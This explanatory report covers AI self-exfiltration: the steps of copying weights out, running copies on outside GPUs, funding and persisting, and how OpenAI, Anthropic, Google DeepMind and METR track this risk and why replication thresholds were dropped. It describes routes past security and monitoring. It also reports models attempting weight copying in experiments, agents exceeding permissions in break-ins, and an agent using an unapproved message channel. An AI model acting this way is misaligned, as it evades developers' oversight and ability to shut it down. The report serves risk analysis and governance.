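# Self-exfiltration risk: how frontier AI developers track it and what METR contributes

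## What is self-exfiltration, and what would it take?

Self-exfiltration is when an AI system, without authorisation, copies its own weights or another model's to computers that its developer does not control. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run the model, retrain it or pass it on. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights on machines it owns or rents and lets customers send requests over the internet. The developer can then monitor the model, change it or switch it off, but it could not do this to a copy running elsewhere. Self-exfiltration is therefore part of the wider subject of loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system.

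Three of the leading developers are OpenAI (which makes GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Each has a safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks it assesses and what it does about them. Each also reports a new model's safety tests in a system card, which Google calls a model card. A risk report is broader and covers a company's models and safeguards together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under version 3 of its framework. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that assesses these risks from outside the companies.

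The LessWrong post *linkpost for jan leike on self exfiltration* quotes alignment researcher Jan Leike's rule of thumb for whether a developer controls a model: "is the model running on your servers". Several events that people confuse with self-exfiltration give different results on that test.

### Four neighbouring cases

People can steal weights too. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) distinguishes models that act on their own initiative from human adversaries such as foreign governments and criminal organisations. The developer loses the same thing either way, and the new holder can train the safety measures out of the model. A company can guard against human thieves by vetting its staff and hardening its network. To guard against self-exfiltration, it also has to treat its own model, which may be writing the company's code and running its experiments, as a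 possible insider threat. The essay *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* counts the AI itself, disloyal employees and outside hackers as potential attackers, acting alone or together.

An agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) can also leave its test environment without moving its weights. Developers run agents in sandboxes, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that execute a model's actions. The weights are normally stored elsewhere. Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* divides the work among three machines. An inference server holds the weights and generates text, a scaffold server tracks the agent's progress and passes on its commands, and an execution server runs them. An agent that gets out of the execution server may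 reach the internet or another company's network without getting any closer to its weights. Redwood gives the example of a Claude agent working on someone's laptop. The laptop has no access to Anthropic's data centre, so the agent is no better placed to take the weights than any other outside hacker. This separation is a design choice, though, and some research probably requires weights on the machine where the agent works.

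People argued publicly about the difference in the summer of 2026, after agents in cybersecurity tests got into outside organisations' systems. The agents were driven by the task at hand rather than any broader goal, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology. The LessWrong post *but have the weights left the server* called on OpenAI to show that no copy of the weights had got away. Commenters replied that the weights were almost certainly on separate and better-guarded machines. That is a good reason to think the weights are unlikely to have escaped, but it isn't a substitute for checking.

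Some experiments test whether AI agents can copy an openly available model. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, had agents break into deliberately vulnerable servers and set up working copies of a model there. The model was always a version of Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, so no developer lost control of anything it was guarding. Claude and GPT agents also copied Qwen, because they had no access to their own weights. Such experiments provide evidence about the later stages of an escape, when a copy has to run on someone else's hardware, but little evidence about whether a closed model could get its weights out in the first place.

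METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Self-exfiltrated copies working on outside servers would meet that definition, and so would agents running secretly on the developer's own computers, even if no weights were moved. Anthropic analyses the internal version separately, because a hidden internal deployment poses a significant risk only if it keeps operating effectively. Weights on an outside server are dangerous even if the copy there never accomplishes anything, because they may be easier to steal from that server than from Anthropic's. A developer that discovers an internal deployment can also turn off the hardware, because it owns it.

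### The steps of an escape

In the scenario in Anthropic's report, a model copies weights to an outside server, sets up the software it needs to run there, and then supports itself by paying for or stealing more computing power. RepliBench, a 2025 test suite that Air and colleagues describe, divides the ability to do this into similar parts: obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, deploying onto computers and persisting.

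A model must first reach its weights, which takes knowledge of the developer's systems, considerable planning and the skill to get past security controls. The developer can monitor this step best, because it owns the machines and can usually read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Anthropic thought it very likely that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026, would have to make such a plan obvious in its written reasoning, and would fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. Someone still has to notice and understand the signs. According to OpenAI, one of its teams saw an agent using an unapproved message channel in late May 2026, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident in early July did not know about the channel or understand what it meant.

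Model weights are hard to exfiltrate partly because they are so large. The larger Qwen model in the Palisade experiments takes up about 119 gigabytes, and the leading closed models are probably much larger. An agent would need a connection that can carry that much data and a machine to receive it, and Redwood Research sees little reason why an agent should have either by default. Developers can also cap outgoing traffic, which makes a large transfer slow and conspicuous. A file of that size would stand out on an ordinary network, but much less so in AI companies and data centres, where, as Air and colleagues note, large model transfers are routine.

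The copy then needs computers with suitable chips, mainly graphics processors (GPUs) with enough memory to hold the model. Only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have them. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck for self-replication outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that have this hardware and can be broken into. Their experiments skipped this stage by giving the agent its target.

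Renting hardware avoids the search but requires money. The two GPUs that ran the larger Qwen model cost $5 to $8 an hour, or roughly $3,600 to $5,800 for a 30-day month. A modest criminal or legitimate business could cover that, but the agent would need an income, a way to pay and an account that the provider does not close. A frontier model would also need considerably more hardware. Anthropic saw a substantial risk that an exfiltrated Claude Opus 4.6 would shut down for lack of funds or through technical errors, even if nobody tried to stop it. Developers have since released stronger models, so this assessment has to be tested again with each generation.

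By this stage, parties other than the developer hold most of the evidence. Cloud companies see the purchases and unpaid bills, and the owner of a hijacked server may see its chips working at odd hours. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 specialists about how outsiders might detect an AI system beyond human control. It rates unexpected connections or replication across infrastructure as highly valuable evidence that is hard for outsiders to obtain, though feasible with regulatory access. These ratings rest on expert judgement because, as of June 2026, nobody had confirmed a real incident of the kind the paper models.

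An agent must complete every step to self-exfiltrate, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that it had a four-in-five chance of completing each of five steps: reaching the weights, moving them, finding computers to run them on, keeping access to those computers and avoiding an early shutdown. It would complete all five about one time in three. Real steps are not independent in this way, since a system able to defeat a frontier developer's security could probably also rent a server. Running a great many agents also creates many chances for one to succeed, although each failure the company notices is a warning and gives it a chance to close that route.

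### After the escape

In July 2023, METR proposed the concept of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), the capacity of an agent to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles in the wild. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that METR's framework explicitly did not require a model to be able to exfiltrate its weights. For instance, an agent might run its own software on an outside computer while buying access to a model that a developer hosts. The developer could still cut off that agent's access to the model, which it could not do if the agent had its own copy of the weights.

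METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) examines what happens once agents are at large. Air and colleagues credit it with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. These agents obtain money or computers, use them to run more copies of themselves, and have those copies obtain more. The population grows if each copy, on average, buys or seizes enough hardware for more than one further copy before someone shuts it down; otherwise it shrinks.

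It is doubtful that the ratio would stay above one for long. Suitable chips are scarce and valuable, so their owners have reason to notice unauthorized use. Anthropic also thought that even a successful outside operation had less potential for catastrophic or irreversible harm than most of the other routes in its report, such as sabotage of safety research from within. Bollinger and colleagues expect weight exfiltration to become a less central concern, because AI ability increasingly comes from heavy computation when a model runs, and a small number of cloud providers supply that computation. On that view, an escaped copy with a handful of chips would be much weaker than the original.

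The counterargument is that none of these barriers is fixed. Smaller models keep improving, and Air and colleagues raise the possibility that an escaped system might pass on its abilities to a cheaper model that runs on ordinary hardware. Bollinger and colleagues themselves note that outsiders can see less of an agent as it moves from cloud services to machines it runs locally. The risk therefore depends heavily on how wide the gap remains between the resources the best models need and those an escaped agent could obtain.

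Even if an escaped model struggled to grow, its escape would probably be irreversible. Leike argues, in passages reproduced in *linkpost for jan leike on self exfiltration*, that copies and backups are so easy to make and so hard to find that securing every one is likely impossible. A developer that legally owns the model may still need the cooperation of whoever runs the server. In the Palisade experiments, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, which Air and colleagues compare with a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intrusion. The comparison overstates the likely speed of spread, since their agents were given weak, well-equipped targets. But a stored file needs no GPUs or income, so an escaped model could run out of money within a week and leave behind a copy that someone else starts up a year later.

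### Capability, inclination and safeguards

The risk of self-exfiltration depends on more than whether a model is able to escape. Air and colleagues divide self-replication into capability (whether a system can succeed if it tries) and propensity (whether it tries at all). METR also considers the developer's defences, and assesses risk in terms of means, motive and opportunity. Even a very capable model poses little risk of self-exfiltration if it has no inclination to leave, though people may still steal it. The risk is also low while a model's attempts are clumsy and its developer is watching, even if it tries often. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

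Inclination is the hardest of the three to measure. Models have tried to copy their weights in experiments that gave them a reason to, such as the prospect of replacement or unwelcome retraining. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations up to late 2025, according to Air and colleagues. But a model could copy itself without a lasting wish to survive. An agent with a long task does better if it keeps running and has more resources, so copying itself could serve almost any goal. The agents in the 2026 break-ins went far beyond what they were allowed to do just to finish a test.

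The three factors also change as models become more capable. A more capable model can evade monitoring that contained its predecessor, and it may recognise a test and behave well during it, which weakens the evidence about its inclinations. Safeguards that were adequate for one model may be inadequate for the next, even if they haven't changed. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months.

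## Which risks do OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and METR name as priorities?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each treat self-exfiltration as part of a wider risk, such as loss of control or misalignment (an AI system acting on aims that its developer or user did not intend), rather than as a priority in its own right. That wider risk category determines what each company has promised to do about a model that could escape. METR comes closest to naming self-exfiltration itself, because self-exfiltrated copies are one form of the rogue deployments it assesses.

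The companies often revise their lists of priority risks. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, but it still applied that version to a new model in September. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. METR has no such policy because it doesn't build frontier models, so its priorities are the threats it chooses to assess.

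### Weapons, cyberattacks and automated research

The developers' frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or further review. All three companies have thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process without human intervention. Anthropic also separates existing weapons from novel ones, while Google DeepMind includes radiological and nuclear weapons in the same domain.

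All three also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but their definitions differ more here. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's lower level applies to a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and its higher level to one that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly the same cost.

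Anthropic would consider its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers for no more than about five times the cost. It would also count a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly came from automated research. In Anthropic's example, if better algorithms and more computing power normally increase effective computing power ninefold each year, a year at double the pace would increase it 81-fold (9 × 9). A steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic admits that this threshold has been hard to pin down.

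Cybersecurity is a priority for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for it. Google DeepMind also lists harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. It describes its threshold for this risk as exploratory.

Two of these priorities, automated research and hacking, bear directly on self-exfiltration. A model that does a company's research needs wide access to the company's computers, and a model that can break into well-defended systems has much of the skill it would need to reach its own weights. A company can therefore have strong safeguards against escape without listing escape as a risk, if its thresholds for research and hacking require them.

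### How OpenAI decides what to track

OpenAI calls its three main areas (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) Tracked Categories. OpenAI tracks a risk in this way if it meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
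3. **Severe:** a plausible scenario would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those resources using the tools of about 2021, without frontier AI.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

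Risks that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five criteria can become Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without setting formal thresholds. The five Research Categories are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests), undermining safeguards, nuclear and radiological threats, and autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA).

OpenAI put ARA on the second list because it did not consider the threat models mature enough. Self-exfiltration does seem to meet some of the criteria. An escaped copy may be impossible to recall, which fits the fifth criterion, and a self-sustaining population of AI agents would certainly be new. The third criterion, severity, is harder to meet because an escape does not itself kill anyone, so OpenAI would need a credible account of what the copies do next. Measurement is also difficult because no developer can safely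 let a model try the whole sequence.

OpenAI also defines ARA narrowly, as a model that can survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". An agent that broke into servers to run copies of itself would fall outside ARA because it would be using cybersecurity capabilities. The definition still covers cases such as an agent that rents its servers and pays for them through fraud.

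A closed model would almost certainly have to defeat some security controls to get its weights out, so the cybersecurity thresholds in OpenAI's framework are the most relevant to the early steps of an escape. OpenAI warns that a model with High cyber capability and long-range autonomy might get past sandboxes and monitoring, which could compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate every other risk. Its description of the Critical level includes attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

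### Where the other organisations put an escaping model

Anthropic reduced its ARA threshold to a checkpoint in 2024, and ARA no longer appears among its thresholds. The closest current threshold covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Anthropic asks whether such a system could plausibly carry out sabotage that would irreversibly and substantially raise the chance of a later global catastrophe.

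Anthropic expects this to apply in the near term mainly to models working inside major AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their successors or with evidence about their safety. A model could do this without moving its weights. The policy does discuss weight theft, but in connection with human attackers.

Anthropic's risk reports can cover more than its policy requires. The company publishes one every three to six months, and each, including the August 2026 report, must cover at least the threat models behind the policy's four thresholds: existing chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The February report included copying weights to an outside server among the ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic therefore analyses self-exfiltration, though no threshold depends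 on it.

Google DeepMind mentions the risk directly in one sentence on security, stating that measures that protect the weights "also protect against the risk of the model exfiltrating itself". The sentence is in the part of its framework on misalignment and machine-learning research and development (ML R&D), two topics that the company merged into one domain in version 3.1.

The merged domain has two tiers. The lower tier is a Tracked Capability Level, a type of threshold Google DeepMind introduced in April 2026 for significant but less than severe risks. (It is unrelated to OpenAI's Tracked Categories.) A model reaches this level when it knows enough about its own situation, and is good enough at getting around basic oversight, that Google DeepMind cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". The upper tier consists of the two Critical Capability Levels for ML R&D,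 at which the company thinks risks from misalignment, misuse and wider disruption could become severe.

A model that was very good at hiding, planning and moving its weights, but of little use in speeding up AI research, would therefore reach only the lower tier in this domain, which has no recommended level of security. Google DeepMind recommends specific levels only for the ML R&D thresholds. It takes them from a scale by RAND, a US research organisation, that grades the protection of weights by how capable an attacker it should stop. The company acknowledges that RAND did not design the scale for this domain. The gap may be small in practice, because a model able to plan a difficult escape would probably be a strong researcher too. But the more specific commitments still depend on the model's research ability, which is only indirect evidence of whether it could escape.

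In its 2025 reports on individual models, METR assessed AI R&D automation, rogue replication and sabotage as separate threats. In 2026 it organised its work around loss of control and rogue deployment. Rogue deployment includes hidden deployments inside the AI company, which a focus on replication in the outside world would miss. Assessors can also treat an event as serious without first establishing whether any weights moved. But the term covers events that need very different remedies, depending on who owns the hardware.

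METR has also influenced the developers' own lists. OpenAI drew on the idea of responsible scaling policies, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that covers its legal duties, credits METR with introducing that idea.

### What crossing a threshold triggers

| Organisation | Named priorities | Where self-exfiltration falls | Does a threshold attach? | What crossing it triggers |
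|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | ARA, or cybersecurity if the model hacks its way out | None for ARA; High and Critical for cybersecurity | High: security controls, misuse safeguards, and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
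| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | A judgement on whether the remaining risk is acceptable; no deployment if it is not |
| Anthropic | Existing and novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated R&D | Closest to misaligned AI; risk reports analyse it | None of its own; one for misaligned AI | An account of capabilities, monitoring and risk in the risk reports |
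| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; ML R&D and misalignment | ML R&D and misalignment | None of its own; one for stealth and situational awareness | Periodic risk assessments, with more safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| METR | 2025: AI R&D automation, rogue replication, sabotage. 2026: loss of control, rogue deployment | A form of rogue deployment | None that binds a developer | Nothing automatic; METR publishes its assessment |

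According to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, cybersecurity is the only category in OpenAI's framework whose thresholds require safeguards against misalignment. A model that reaches High in AI self-improvement triggers only security controls. OpenAI does ask for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model combines long-range autonomy with a High or Critical capability in any Tracked Category, but it sets no formal threshold for long-range autonomy.

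The cybersecurity category was first tested at the Critical level in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. The framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused the Astra activities that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements and continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. This pause was narrower than the halt the framework calls for, though OpenAI could argue that its new requirements supplied the Critical standard.

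OpenAI confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model met the threshold. By then it believed its safeguards were sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later. It had planned for people using Astra for attacks and for Astra taking unauthorised harmful actions. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its internal precautions included stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of everything the model did, and an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. All of these would make self-exfiltration harder, but OpenAI's trigger for them was hacking ability, and ARA remained a Research Category.

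Google DeepMind, by contrast, classes its cyber threshold as a misuse risk, meaning that the danger comes from people who use the model. When a model reaches this threshold, the company must show that safeguards are adequate before deploying the model externally, but not before using it internally or developing it further. Google DeepMind covers high-risk internal use through the merged domain instead. For a model that reaches an ML R&D threshold, it requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. For a model that reaches only the stealth threshold, it requires a less demanding risk assessment. It can accept the risk if it thinks the model is very unlikely to have dangerous inclinations, though these are the hardest thing to measure.

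The company also makes these judgements itself. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* counts the new lower thresholds as an improvement but criticises the framework's thin governance section and limited external accountability.

Anthropic's thresholds are less binding. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For misaligned systems, it plans to report on the models' abilities and inclinations, on monitoring, and on the overall risk. It recommends that developers go further and make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out the kind of sabotage described above. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it.

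Its reason is that the total risk depends on every leading developer. If one company paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI advanced, and the paused company would lose its chance to do safety research on the strongest models. The problem is real, but any developer can cite it to justify carrying on. Anthropic limits its own use of this argument in some cases. If it had clear evidence that it was well ahead with a model capable of automating AI research, it would delay development as needed until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk.

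Anthropic has made a firmer commitment on disclosure. If it determines that a model deployed only internally could pose misalignment or automated-research risks significantly greater than those of any model it has publicly analysed, it will publish an analysis within 30 days. This matters for self-exfiltration because a model could attempt to escape before its release.

### How the law shapes the lists

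OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets legal requirements, mainly those of California and the European Union. It still sets out what it considers the most serious risks in its *Preparedness Framework*. The clearest difference is that only the *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate categories for loss of control and harmful manipulation.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must be involved in one of three ways:

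- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Self-exfiltration fits the last of these most directly. SB 53 also uses the phrase "loss of control" in its incident-reporting rules but does not define it.

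Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code defines loss of control as the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible causes it lists include misalignment, deception, self-improvement, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and power-seeking.

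OpenAI's definition combines the EU's and California's. It begins with the EU's wording about the inability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", then adds California's language about evading the developer's or user's controls and about conduct that would be a serious crime if a person committed it. It lists misalignment, deception and self-improvement as causes, but omits self-replication and power-seeking, which the EU includes. The omission may make little practical difference, since a model that copied itself to an outside server would be evading its developer's controls.

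OpenAI does not name self-replication in its three tiers for loss of control either. A first-tier model can complete complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow situations when strongly prompted to. A second-tier model works at about the level of an expert and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. A third-tier model outperforms the best experts at most complex projects and can work alone for long periods, and monitoring cannot reliably show whether it is escaping human control. The examples for this tier include acquiring resources and expanding "against active countermeasures", which is close to ARA. OpenAI describes all the tiers as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. It attaches no fixed response to any tier, so reaching the third would not automatically stop development.

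California's law sets a much lower threshold for harm than the companies' own frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers risks of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and Anthropic's policy covers outcomes such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. An escape that led to 60 deaths could count as a catastrophe under the law but fall below both companies' thresholds. Anthropic handles these differences by keeping legal compliance in separate documents and using "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense. So far, the law has mostly added a second list of risks at OpenAI and Anthropic rather than changing the companies' own lists.

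SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI therefore extends its legal framework to some internal deployments, where a model would be closest to its own weights.

The two sets of rules also treat an actual escape differently. In California, a developer has to report the unauthorised exfiltration of model weights if it results in death or bodily injury. An escape that hurt nobody could still be reportable if, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU Code lists self-exfiltration among serious cybersecurity breaches and gives signatories five days to make an initial report. A developer that found an unused copy of its weights on a rented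 server would probably have to report it to the EU, while its duty in California would depend on how the model had got there.

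## Why did developers stop using self-replication as a threshold of its own?

In mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep the copies running, but by the end of April 2025 none of them did. The developers have explained what was wrong with the early thresholds better than they have explained why they didn't replace them with improved versions.

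### The first thresholds

Anthropic (2023) published the earliest of the three frameworks, version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. The policy named misuse and "autonomy and replication" as two general sources of catastrophic risk. It sorted safety measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic's model at the time, Claude 2, was at ASL-2. A later model would need ASL-3 measures if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability".

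Anthropic defined those early signs by a test score. It would give the model tasks that a human expert could complete in roughly two to eight hours, using skills such as gathering resources and navigating computer systems. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic thought a 10% success rate would probably be easy to improve. The model reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks, so on the policy's five sample tasks, three successes in 50 attempts could be enough.

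Anthropic deliberately set the bar low so that it would have a warning before a model became dangerous and could tighten security first, or pause training if it wasn't ready. It did not regard an ASL-3 model as an escape risk, since such a model would probably not survive in the outside world and was "unlikely to overcome even simple security measures" around its own weights. The extra security at ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop people from stealing the model. Anthropic's early guess was that an ASL-4 model would be "unambiguously capable of replicating, accumulating resources, and avoiding being shut down", but that people could still stop it with a focused effort.

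OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December and listed model autonomy as one of four tracked risks. A model could reach the top grade, Critical, in three ways: it "can profitably survive and replicate in the wild given minimal human instruction", it "can self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security", or it can do AI research fully autonomously. OpenAI reasoned that a model that had escaped or was replicating would be very difficult to control. It promised not to develop a Critical model further, except to make it safer, until safeguards had brought the risk down to High.

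Of the three companies, only OpenAI made self-exfiltration a threshold. The wording referred to current security, so the same model could fall below the threshold if its defences improved. This is a sensible way to describe the risk but awkward to test, because testers have to let the model attack the real defences or a faithful copy of them. OpenAI sketched such a test in a sample scorecard, to check whether a model could get through any important layer of protection around its weights.

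Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning R&D. Its autonomy level, as quoted by the news site DailyAI, described a model that could acquire resources and use them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised to test their models for severe risks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only three of them, including Google DeepMind, had already released detailed policies. All three treated a model's ability to act and spread on its own as a reason for stronger safeguards.

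### What replaced them

In October 2024, Anthropic turned its replication threshold into a "checkpoint". A model would reach it by performing a wide range of advanced software engineering tasks that "could be precursors to full autonomous replication or automated AI R&D". The tasks would still take an expert two to eight hours. The main change was that reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, whereas reaching the old threshold triggered ASL-3 automatically.

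The automatic trigger moved to a much more demanding ability, either automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speeding up AI progress. Anthropic put that speedup at roughly a 1,000-fold increase in effective training compute (a measure that combines computing power with better methods) in one year, compared with a recent average of 35-fold a year.

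Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, has no replication checkpoint either. The closest of its four thresholds covers misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and replication appears only in the changelog entry for 2024.

Google DeepMind's first framework focused mainly on misuse. In February 2025, the company said it also wanted to address deceptive alignment, "the risk of an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control" (Google DeepMind, 2025). It would look for instrumental reasoning, meaning here a model's ability to scheme against oversight. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's new AI safety guidelines* describes two levels. At the lower level, automated systems would monitor a model's written reasoning. At the higher level, a model might get around that monitoring, and Google DeepMind had no settled response. In version 3.0 of the framework,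 published in September 2025, the company still described its approach to misalignment as exploratory.

In April 2025, OpenAI divided its autonomy category into three. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) became Research Categories, which have no formal thresholds. In 2023, OpenAI would have rated a model Critical just for being able to survive and replicate. To meet the narrower definition of ARA, a model must also be able to commit crimes that together cause severe harm. OpenAI also removed the wording about self-exfiltration. The only response it lists for ARA is to convert it into a Tracked Category, so if a model showed the ability, OpenAI would have to write a threshold when it already needed one.

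### The developers' reasons

Anthropic said it had set the bar too low. It had adopted the threshold in "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the threats, and it now believed that the abilities it had first considered "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard". This is consistent with its 2023 statement that an ASL-3 model would be unlikely to escape. *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had also described the score's 50% boundary as "difficult to quantify in terms of societal risk".

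OpenAI considered the threat models for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) and long-range autonomy immature. By contrast, it saw self-improvement as a distinct risk that was plausible, new and potentially irremediable, and that needed different tests. Immaturity is a weaker reason to have no threshold than to call one provisional, as OpenAI had done in 2023 when it described all its risk levels as speculative. This is particularly true for an event that OpenAI had recently placed at its highest risk level.

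Both companies also treat replication as dependent on other abilities. Anthropic chose software engineering for its checkpoint because a model would need it for both replication and automated research. OpenAI leaves hacking to its cybersecurity thresholds, which cover the early steps of an escape better than the later ones. A copy that rents its servers, as in Google DeepMind's original wording, might pay for them through fraud or ordinary work, and neither activity has a threshold.

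Another reason is that a misaligned model can do great harm without leaving the developer's systems. When Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders, it argued that the threats from models able to automate research generally did not depend on stolen weights. It was more concerned about "autonomous internal sabotage". Google DeepMind's interest in models that undermine human control suggests a similar concern. A replication score measures a model's ability to cause harm by one route, whereas a wider assessment can also consider the model's inclinations, its access and the quality of monitoring. But a wider assessment relies on the developer's judgement, which outsiders cannot check against an agreed score.

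Escape also became less prominent in how Anthropic described its safeguards. In 2023, one of Anthropic's two examples of "containment risks" was a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use". In 2024, it replaced containment measures with security standards, which it described as protection against "malicious actors". It mentioned AI systems that try to subvert their operators' goals only as an example of a future risk that might lead it to refine the framework.

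### Did the companies remove a line as models approached it?

Critics objected to Anthropic's change as soon as it appeared. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* argues that the company "downgraded" replication and replaced it with a "substantially riskier" criterion, because a model that can replicate is already concerning, while one that can do AI research could be catastrophic. The post also claims that Anthropic did not commit to any specific action at the checkpoint, which slightly overstates the case. Anthropic said it aimed to have met the ASL-3 security standard by then, or be close to it, and that it would report on its progress and update its list of thresholds to consider additional risks. This is still a much weaker commitment than a promise to pause until the standard is met.

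The wider accusation is that developers removed a measurable threshold just as their models were approaching it. The timing fits the accusation but does not show that the companies acted for that reason. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it acknowledged that its models had in some cases clearly approached its thresholds, though its example was biology. In the same year, Air and colleagues showed that agents could copy an openly available model onto deliberately vulnerable servers. Anthropic's threshold was also never as firm as the 50% figure suggests, because Anthropic had called its five tasks placeholders and said they would "almost certainly change substantially".

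Dropping the replication threshold also had only a brief effect on security. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that they would help people make chemical or biological weapons. Even if a model had met the replication threshold on the day Anthropic dropped it, the change would have delayed those safeguards by about seven months.

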